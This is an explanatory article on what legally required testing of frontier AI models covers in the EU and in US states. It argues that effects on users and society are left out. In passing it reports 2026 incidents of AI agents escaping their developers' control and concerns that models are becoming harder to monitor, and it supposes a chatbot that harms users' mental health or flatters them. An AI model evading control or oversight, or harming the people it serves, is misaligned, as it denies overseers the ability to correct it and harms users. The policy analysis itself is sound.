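# What legally required tests of frontier AI models leave out: effects on users and on society

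## The three layers of AI evaluation

Since August 2025 the European Union has required the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to assess those models for severe risks and report the results. In the United States, a Californian law on severe risks from such models took effect in January 2026, and New York enacted one in December 2025 that takes effect later. Much of this assessment consists of evaluations, which systematically measure a model's behaviour or effects and judge the results against a standard. In most evaluations, testers examine a model on its own by giving it questions or tasks and grading its output. Some researchers want the law to also require evaluations of how a model affects its users and the institutions and markets that its use may change. Others would limit the legal duties to tests for dangerous abilities, at least until measurements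 of these wider effects improve. A framework published in 2023 by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides evaluation into three layers that are useful for describing this dispute: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

### Evaluations, models and products

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines evaluation as measuring an AI system's performance or impact. A safety evaluation covers harm that has happened or might happen. In an exploratory evaluation, a tester probes a system without a fixed plan to see what goes wrong. A directed evaluation has four steps. The evaluators choose a target, such as bias; turn it into something observable, such as how often an image generator shows nurses as women; measure it; and judge the result against some idea of what is fair or safe enough. Every step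 involves value judgements, most plainly the last, because measurement cannot determine how much error people should tolerate.

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. People use it through a product, which a company builds by adding an interface, standing instructions, filters that block some outputs, and often connections to other software. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different applications. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model, and a "downstream provider" is whoever integrates a model into a system, whether the model is their own or another firm's.

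This difference matters for testing because many products can share one model. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a tendency to state falsehoods is more worrying in an application that delivers news than in a tool for creative writing, even if the error rate is the same. Authors also define "system" differently. Weidinger and colleagues use it for a model together with its filters and any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), ready to go into a product. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by much the same team, also counts finished applications as systems.

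A sociotechnical approach treats a technology together with the people and institutions around it. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives a founding principle of sociotechnical theory: the interaction of social and technical factors creates the conditions in which a system succeeds or fails. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) uses a related idea from research on human–computer interaction. Ackerman (2000) described an unavoidable gap between what people need from a technology where they use it and what the technology can do, because human activity is flexible and nuanced while computational mechanisms are rigid. Liao and Xiao conclude that an evaluation done outside real use is a proxy for people's needs. It takes fewer resources than studying real use but is less faithful, and they say its designers should state what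 it misses.

### What each layer covers

The layers differ in the object under study, and each takes in more of the surroundings than the one before.

At the capability layer, evaluators study the model and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters. Human annotators may grade outputs against a set of rules. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a clear standard of success, automate similar grading. Developers run them repeatedly during training because they are comparatively quick and cheap and allow comparison between models. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or other AI models try to provoke harmful output. These methods can give early warning of harm, but they do not measure harm to actual people. Benchmark results can also be unreliable, because the answers may have been in the model's training data, and a model may score high on one benchmark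 and low on another that supposedly measures the same quality. Red-teamers are limited by their own skill and imagination, and new kinds of failure typically emerge once the public is using a system.

Evaluations at the human-interaction layer always need human participants, because researchers are studying their experience. Researchers may run a controlled experiment, for example on whether people rely too heavily on a system's advice. They may do user research on a particular product by watching people work with it, interviewing them or asking them to think aloud. Or they may passively monitor a live service through transcripts and activity records. They can also evaluate a person and a machine as a pair, for example by comparing the code that a programmer writes with an AI assistant to the code that two people write together.

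Laboratory experiments isolate causes well, but their results may not carry over to ordinary use. Small experiments will also miss small effects that add up across a large population, and participants too often come from rich, industrialised democracies. User research on one product is often little help in understanding another. Passive monitoring captures ordinary use but seldom shows causes. Even good studies of users give limited insight into effects that emerge only when a whole industry or public adopts the technology.

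Those effects belong to the systemic-impact layer, where evaluators study the wider setting, such as a labour market, public debate, the natural environment, or even the way one hospital provides care. An institution can pilot a system under close observation, or a developer can release it in stages. Researchers can carry out impact assessments before or after deployment. They can also forecast effects, for example by comparing what AI systems can do with the tasks that make up a job.

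Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the results are uncertain. An effect that appears in a small pilot can disappear when everybody adopts the same tool. Assessments after the fact rely largely on observational data, which makes it hard to establish causes, and they come too late to guide the model's development. Job forecasts depend heavily on assumptions, because the same overlap between a model's abilities and a worker's tasks could make the worker more productive or put them out of work.

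The framework takes its central idea from system safety, an approach to safety engineering for which the paper relies on Nancy Leveson's work. Older safety practice developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings. Engineers examined how each component could fail and treated the combined findings as an assessment of the whole. That approach works poorly where people and software interact freely, because the combination can be dangerous even if every part works as designed. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws a similar lesson from transport, aerospace and pharmaceutical engineering, that safety metrics must apply to real-world performance. The analogy fits less well in one respect, because an aircraft has a known purpose, whereas nobody can list in advance every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model. Weidinger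 and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that evaluators start with hypothetical uses, the riskiest first, and monitor actual uses later.

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for the company's website, draws the layers as concentric rings. According to the full paper, no layer ranks above another, and evaluators can start work on all three early and at the same time, rather than testing the model first, then effects on users, then effects on society. While a system is still in development, they can inspect its training data, study the psychological mechanisms through which it might do harm, and look at the economic effects of comparable technologies. The outer layers also affect the inner ones, because the opinions of the people who annotate data shape how the model behaves.

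The boundaries between the layers are also gradual. The energy a model uses per answer is a capability measure, but whether a data centre strains a nearby water supply needs local study at the systemic layer. Evaluators can work on the layers in any order, but the most direct evidence about society comes last. Weidinger and colleagues write that researchers can anticipate societal harms before deployment but can measure them empirically only afterwards, once enough people use the system. This is important for any law that requires testing before release.

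### Misinformation at each layer

The paper examines one risk, misinformation, in detail. In May 2023, an AI-generated image that spread widely on Twitter led several news outlets to mistakenly report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. To understand the risk behind such an episode, an evaluator would need three kinds of information.

Evaluation at the capability layer can measure how often a system produces falsehoods. The TruthfulQA benchmark asks open-ended questions and measures how often a model gives false answers that it learned by imitating human writing. Other tests compare outputs with Wikipedia or have annotators check whether identified sources support them. Studies of users cannot measure this error rate because users often fail to notice falsehoods. But falsity is a poor guide to harm. A test of factual accuracy alone would score a realistic video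 of a cat scuba diving the same as a plausible picture of smoke over a government building, although the video will mislead hardly anyone and the picture may mislead many people.

Testing whether people believe a falsehood requires human participants. At the human-interaction layer, experimenters can show participants genuine and synthetic material and record which they take to be real, or measure their opinions before and after they read an AI-written argument. Several of the studies that Weidinger and colleagues cite found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation, even though the studies used weaker systems from 2023 and earlier.

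Such experiments also find effects that would be hard to predict from a model's outputs. Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that warning labels on some false content can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled content. A labelling tool could therefore pass every technical test of whether it labels the right content and still leave some readers worse informed. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to test that finding again for generative AI.

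AI systems may also affect public knowledge as a whole. Trust in the news media may have fallen across a population since these systems spread, or misleading synthetic material may make up a growing share of what people read and watch. Benchmarks and laboratory studies cannot detect these changes, which exist only at the scale of a society. Evaluators need population surveys and representative records of what people consume. Allen and colleagues used such records in 2020 to estimate how much fake news Americans saw across mobile, desktop and television, and the DeepMind paper proposes extending the approach to synthetic content. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied generative AI more directly by comparing activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with different levels of access to an AI system.

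AI outputs can cause harm at this scale without deceiving anyone. People who know that convincing fakes exist may begin to dismiss genuine footage, including evidence of wrongdoing. But trust in the media can fall for many reasons, and a survey that records the fall does not show whether any AI system contributed to it. To find out, researchers have to go back to what the systems produce and how people respond.

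### The 2023 review of existing evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues also counted existing evaluations, collecting all those that they and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Each entry had to be either a set of model inputs with a metric or the application of a method such as red teaming or a user study, and its publication had to report results from a generative AI system. The team coded each entry by output type (text, image, audio, video or a combination), risk area and layer. Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% of the evaluations belonged to the capability layer, 9.1% to human interaction and 5.3% to systemic impact.

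Rauh and colleagues call this imbalance the context gap. They attribute it partly to habit, because AI practitioners know and favour automated benchmarks, and partly to the announcements of large new models, in which developers report mainly capability results. They also identify a coverage gap and a multimodal gap. The coverage gap is that several known risks had few evaluations, and even the well-studied risks were covered narrowly: of 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, 17% dealt with associations between binary gender and occupation. The multimodal gap is the shortage of evaluations for output other than text. Three quarters of all the evaluations targeted text, and they found only four for audio and none for video.

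These percentages cover evaluations published as of 2023. They do not measure what any law requires, and the laws now in force came later. The count also gives a small automated benchmark the same weight as a long field study. The outer layers would probably have larger shares if companies published more of their user tests, which they seldom do, as Weidinger and colleagues remark. The condition about generative AI probably lowered those shares too, by excluding older research, for example on social media and political trust, whose methods might transfer.

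Even so, the imbalance is too large to be explained by what the authors happened to read. For the 2024 version, Rauh and colleagues systematically searched academic databases for English-language work from January 2018 to mid-December 2023. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found the same three gaps.

### A two-part division

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into two layers, while the DeepMind framework divides it into three. The two-layer framework grew out of workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, and Oxford University Press published a version of it in a handbook as *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* (2025).

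On one side of the cut is the base system, a model and its components without any predetermined application. Here the authors list seven things to evaluate: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of the people who prepare and moderate data. On the other side are people and society, with five categories: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Every base-system category connects with at least one of these five. An evaluator can measure stereotypes in a model's output without knowing who will use it, for instance, but needs evidence from society to link them to actual discrimination. (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*,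 later counted who reports on the seven base-system categories and left the other five out of scope.)

Both papers say that tests without context give only narrow insight, but their categories do not correspond one to one. "People and society" spans both of DeepMind's outer layers. It includes both overreliance on a chatbot, which an experimenter can study one user at a time, and changes in the labour market. The base system category also covers more than capability. Solaiman and colleagues put the working conditions of data annotators there because an evaluator can examine them before anyone has decided what the model is for, whereas Weidinger and colleagues discuss harm to annotators under human interaction because annotators are people exposed to the model's output.

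*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) again uses three layers but sorts evidence by the kind of knowledge it provides, from abstract knowledge of what a model can do in principle to systematic knowledge of its cumulative effects across organisations and over time. For reading laws, the DeepMind division is more practical than the two-part one because it separates user studies, which a developer can run before release, from shifts in employment, which nobody can observe until the technology is in wide use.

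### Systemic impact and "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act sounds like the third layer but means something different. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, society at large, fundamental rights, public security, safety or public health. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of firms that build on a model and pass it along.

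The legal term refers to a kind of risk, while the systemic-impact layer refers to a kind of evaluation, defined by what it examines. The same risk can be evaluated at all three layers. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of dangerous biological information. At the capability layer, evaluators can test whether a model will produce it. At the human-interaction layer, they can study how likely people are to accidentally follow hazardous instructions when a model serves as a laboratory assistant, or how much difficulty someone with bad intentions would face. At the systemic-impact layer, they can model how a new biological hazard might spread.

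A developer that ran only the capability test could still be assessing a systemic risk in the legal sense. Conversely, if ordinary, inexpensive models were enough to put large numbers of illustrators out of work, the systemic impact would be plain, but the risk would hardly be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A duty to assess systemic risk therefore does not automatically include a duty to evaluate systemic impact. How far the duty to assess risk extends beyond the capability layer depends on the kinds of evidence the detailed rules require.

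## What current laws require developers to test

The AI Act itself gives little detail about the evidence developers must collect. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default are those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce possible systemic risks from their development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Adversarial testing, a capability-layer method, is the only kind of test the article names. The duty to assess risks from use is wider, and for some risks a developer could hardly meet it by studying the model alone.

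The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details and is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission says most of the developers concerned have signed it. Developers that have not signed must show compliance in another way, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, developers must complete four steps in order before they release a model in the EU: identify the risks, gather evidence about each one, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must repeat all four steps if their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or build it into products changes substantially (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

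### Which risks developers must examine

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires developers to always analyse four risks, which Appendix 1.4 calls "specified" systemic risks. These are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents enabled by a model; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or important decision-makers.

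Developers must assess any other risk only if they identify it as systemic. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. Developers then keep only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three conditions concerning advanced capabilities, market impact and spread. Other features count towards inclusion but aren't required, such as a risk that grows with the number of users or damage that is hard to reverse.

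The condition about advanced capabilities probably excludes more social harms than the other two, because older and cheaper models can often do the same damage. A harm is more likely to meet the condition if a model's greater abilities make it worse. For instance, a model that ranks job applicants unfairly may do more damage if employers let only the most capable models make entire hiring decisions.

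When drawing up the list, developers must take into account research, past incidents and what they learn from models already on the market. They must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and from its panel of independent scientists. In doubtful cases they must interpret the appendix in good faith, considering how probable and how severe a harm is. They must describe the whole process in a report to the AI Office. But if a developer follows this process and concludes that its model poses no systemic risk to mental health, the Code does not require it to test for such effects. Critics dispute whether the four specified risks are the right ones.

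### What evidence the Code accepts

Measure 3.1 requires developers to gather information that is not tied to one model for each risk on the final list. The Code suggests eight kinds of method, most of them desk research, such as literature reviews, searches of incident databases and forecasts of general trends. The last covers interviews with lay people, surveys and community consultations, for example about models' effects on people, including vulnerable groups. This work belongs to the human-interaction layer, or to the systemic-impact layer if it follows a whole population. But developers choose among the methods, and how much they must do depends on the risk. For many risks, a literature review and a few expert interviews would probably be enough.

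Measure 3.2 requires developers to test the model itself to assess its "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are the model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances are what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. "Effects" can include effects on people and society, but because of the "and/or", a developer can comply with this sentence without measuring any. The examples of suitable methods include sets of questions, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and human uplift studies. Of the methods listed, only uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model, necessarily measure an effect on people's performance.

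Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows the word "include", in any form, is a minimum requirement. Measure 3.2 requires that evaluations "include open-ended testing", so some open-ended testing is compulsory. Uplift studies are optional because they appear only as an example.

However, the measure also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond what is already best practice among developers. If the best available test of a model's persuasiveness uses human participants, the AI Office could argue that a developer has to run such a test. The recitals partly support that reading, because they allow a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

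Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the results are accurate in the test setting. External validity ordinarily means that the results hold outside the conditions of the test, but the Code defines it more narrowly, as results that can serve as a proxy for "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A test of medical advice could meet that definition by correctly predicting what the model will tell patients, without measuring whether they understand the advice or act on it.

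The same appendix requires testers to try hard to bring out everything a model can do. They must give it the software and tools it is likely to have in products and match the skill of the people who might misuse it. This makes the tests more realistic than a plain benchmark. Testers must also have enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. That is long enough for many capability tests and for a short experiment with users, but an effect that takes months of use to develop would need a longer study.

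### How developers decide whether a risk is acceptable

Developers next model how each risk could lead to harm and estimate its probability and severity. Under Measure 3.4, the estimate can be numerical, such as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". This step can draw on evidence from any layer, including systemic-impact work that a developer can do before release, such as modelling how a disease would spread after an attack.

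Measure 4.1, on risk acceptance, favors capability evidence more strongly. For each of the four specified risks, developers must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model has reached. Developers may add other measures to the definition, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For other risks, they may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are not suitable.

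Under this rule, a developer could set a tier for manipulation at the point where its model changes people's opinions more effectively than a professional campaigner. Only an experiment with human participants would measure this capability directly. Another developer could set the tier by the model's score in simulated conversations with other AI models. Both seem compatible with Measure 4.1, although the second would have more difficulty meeting the standard of external validity. A developer could not define a tier solely by changes in public opinion after earlier models came out, even though such changes would be closer to the harm that the Code describes.

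Developers must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that fail, and they may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. In their report to the AI Office, they must include all relevant test results and explain their assumptions about how people will use the model. They must also monitor the model after release, which may include monitoring its effects on users.

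### EU enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for when discussion is not enough. It also has few staff for the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

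The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Since then, the Commission's public statements have mostly concerned incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In September a spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called this remark new in connection with specific incidents.

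In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions all fall within the specified risks of cyberattack and loss of control. The newsletter's summary mentions no question about mental health, discrimination or other effects on ordinary users.

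The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not the duties on general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Under one of these rules, which is closer to the outer layers of evaluation, certain organisations will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they begin using it, as Uuk reports. This duty falls on the organisation using the system, not on the developer of the underlying model.

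The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). One authority can therefore examine a developer's chatbot together with the model behind it. This should make it easier to compare test results with experience of the product, though the change does not itself require anyone to study users.

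Other EU laws can cover harms that the model rules miss. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Help Net Security reports that the investigation followed the appearance of manipulated sexual images linked to X's AI tool Grok. Such an investigation begins after harm has come to light, whereas the Code is supposed to make developers look for risks before release.

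### What counts as a catastrophe under the state laws

Three American states have adopted testing laws for frontier models, and all three cover a much narrower range of harm than EU law does. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations with too little detail, and the legislature then amended it to match California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers will not need a testing plan under it until 1 January 2028.

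The three laws use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. In the text of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or deployment of one, will do harm above a set size. The model must "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also come "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

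- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these conditions. The amended New York act sets the threshold at "more than fifty" people, but some summaries still give a higher number. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives 100.

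The thresholds exclude smaller harms, so the risk of an attack that would kill 30 people and destroy little property does not count as catastrophic. A fall in share prices of any size does not count as property damage in California or New York. Lost wages would not count either, because they are not damage to property. The laws also exclude harm from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

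The "single incident" condition excludes harm that accumulates. Suppose a model recommends the same dangerous dose of a drug to 60 patients in 60 hospitals, and all of them die. The total is above the threshold, but a developer could argue that these are 60 separate incidents. Even if a court treated the deaths as one incident, the case would probably still fail, because bad medical advice fits none of the three descriptions of what the model must do. Discrimination, a loss of trust in the news and a gradual fall in employment are outside the definition for the same reasons.

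Some serious misuse also falls outside it. The provision on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the model at each step, the attack would have to qualify in some other way. The EU's Code is broader, because its specified risk of cyberattack includes making sophisticated attacks easier for malicious people.

All three laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's default threshold. They don't cover models trained with less computation, however capable those models are. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, beginning by January 2027, whether the state should update its definitions.

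### Following a published testing plan

None of the three acts names a test that developers must run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from using its models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under the framework and of their results. Frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic information, such as a model's intended uses.

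California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan and follow it, but they decide what the plan contains. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore choose a fairly undemanding set of tests, as long as it described them truthfully and carried them out. It could also change the plan later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

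Even so, a company that publishes a promise to run an uplift study on biological weapons before each release breaks the law if it skips one. In New York, a developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The acts also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of compliance.

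The plan can therefore make some human-interaction tests binding, but only if they address catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Each act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If a company also promised in the same document to study its users' loneliness, that promise would probably not legally be part of the framework, and the state would have difficulty enforcing it.

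Under the EU's system, developers also write their own frameworks and set their own tiers, but the Code limits their choices. It names four risks that they must analyse, requires open-ended testing and sets standards of rigour. The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself.

### The federal position in the United States

No federal law requires developers to test frontier models before release. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues, and has relied on voluntary arrangements.

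An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice the government has had more influence than this suggests, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article of October 2026. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Outsiders do not know which layers of evaluation the framework covers. In November The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details.

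The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is also a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until the standards appear, nobody can tell whether they will include studies of users, and following them would be voluntary.

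### The rules compared by layer

In the table below, "required" means that a developer cannot comply without that kind of evidence. "Permitted" means that the developer may use such evidence to meet a duty but does not have to. "Absent" means that the rules contain no duty to which the evidence is relevant.

| Rules | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, four specified risks | Required | Permitted before release; some monitoring required afterwards | Permitted |
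| EU Code, all other risks | Required if the developer identifies the risk as systemic | Permitted on the same condition, with monitoring afterwards | Permitted on the same condition |
| California SB 53 (in effect) | Required as set out in the developer's own plan | Permitted; binding if the plan promises it | Absent, except for modelling a single disaster |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Required as set out in the developer's own plan | Permitted; binding if the plan promises it | Absent, except for modelling a single disaster |
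| Illinois SB 315 (plan required from January 2028) | Required as set out in the developer's own plan | Permitted; binding if the plan promises it | Absent, except for modelling a single disaster |
| US federal rules | Absent as a legal duty; voluntary access before release | Absent | Absent |

### A chatbot that slightly harms many users

Suppose a chatbot based on a frontier model had 50 million regular users, and a year of use raised the share of them with symptoms of depression from 10% to 10.5%. An additional 250,000 people would have symptoms, but nobody could tell from a single user's history whether the chatbot was responsible.

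Ordinary capability tests could easily miss this effect. A model might respond well to every test message about self-harm and still cause damage in another way, for example through long conversations that replace sleep or time with friends. A randomised trial could detect the effect, but by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it would need about 58,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size at the 5% significance level. A developer is unlikely to discover such an effect unless it looks for it.

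California would not require the developer to test whether its chatbot makes people sadder, and neither will New York or Illinois when their laws take effect. This harm builds up over millions of conversations rather than in a single incident, and it does not involve the chatbot helping to build a weapon, committing one of the listed crimes or evading control. Even if the chatbot contributed to some deaths, the definition would almost certainly not cover them. No federal testing duty would apply either.

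The answer under the EU's Code is less certain. Unless the model was steering its users towards some end, the case does not fit the specified risk of harmful manipulation, which concerns strategic distortion of what people believe or do. But public mental health is one of the Code's examples, so the developer should at least consider it when listing possible risks. With 50 million users, the risk might well have a significant impact on the EU market, and it could spread further through other companies' products. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is harder to show. The developer has a good argument for leaving it out if simpler chatbots have the same effect, but a much weaker one if users become attached to this chatbot because it remembers them and converses better than earlier models could.

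If the developer decides that the risk is systemic, it would have to follow the Code's full sequence, which includes gathering existing research, evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimating the harm. Because mental health is not one of the four specified risks, the developer could also set a limit based directly on effects on users, such as the largest acceptable rise in symptoms during a trial, if it could show that capability tiers were unsuitable. If it decides that the risk is not systemic, it would only have to describe how it reached that conclusion in its report to the AI Office. The Office could challenge the decision, but it would have trouble doing so without a large study of users, which no one would have been required to carry out.

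## The case for limiting required tests to dangerous capabilities

The sponsors of the American state laws made them narrow on purpose. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, told TechCrunch that it was "never intended to cover the field and address every risk created by AI" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*). He named discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams as risks for other bills. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, described his law the same way in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025).

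OpenAI wants a federal law along similar lines. On the company's behalf, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" of the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that those laboratories test for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims that people did not intend) and progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. The law would override state laws on the same risks but leave states free to legislate on matters such as youth protection and the environment.

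People who hold this view generally accept that AI can harm users in other ways. They disagree with their critics about which tests the law should require of frontier model developers.

### Severe harms before release, diffuse harms afterwards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for handling severe risks, contains an unusually explicit version of the argument from severity. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible path to causing harm and must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way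 to remedy it.

The last condition explains why the test has to come before release. If a model helps someone spread a pathogen, withdrawing the model will not stop the epidemic. By contrast, a developer can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users too much, and that should stop much of the harm.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria, and said it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The EU's Code of Practice nevertheless makes harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the Code, says that monitoring after release may be a better answer to manipulation than testing models beforehand. It has risk tiers for the other three specified risks but none for manipulation.

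The reasoning is convincing for pathogens, but for diffuse harms it depends on somebody noticing them. The developer of the chatbot that slightly raised depression among its users could change the product, but without a large study it would not know that it needed to. The argument therefore supports measuring such harms later rather than never requiring anyone to measure them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on which Wiener drew for SB 53, similarly proposes a system for reporting harm that occurs after release, though it leaves out effects on employment and the environment.

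Some diffuse harms are also hard to undo. Correcting a chatbot that has encouraged suicide does not reverse the deaths. Bores himself told Tech Brew that Congress should not repeat its experience with social media, which legislators are trying to regulate 10 to 20 years late, and that practices can become too ingrained to change. He was arguing for early action on AI in general, and his point applies at least as well to emotional dependence on chatbots as to biological weapons. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objected to the removal of persuasion, arguing that a preparedness plan should track risks long before they become problems.

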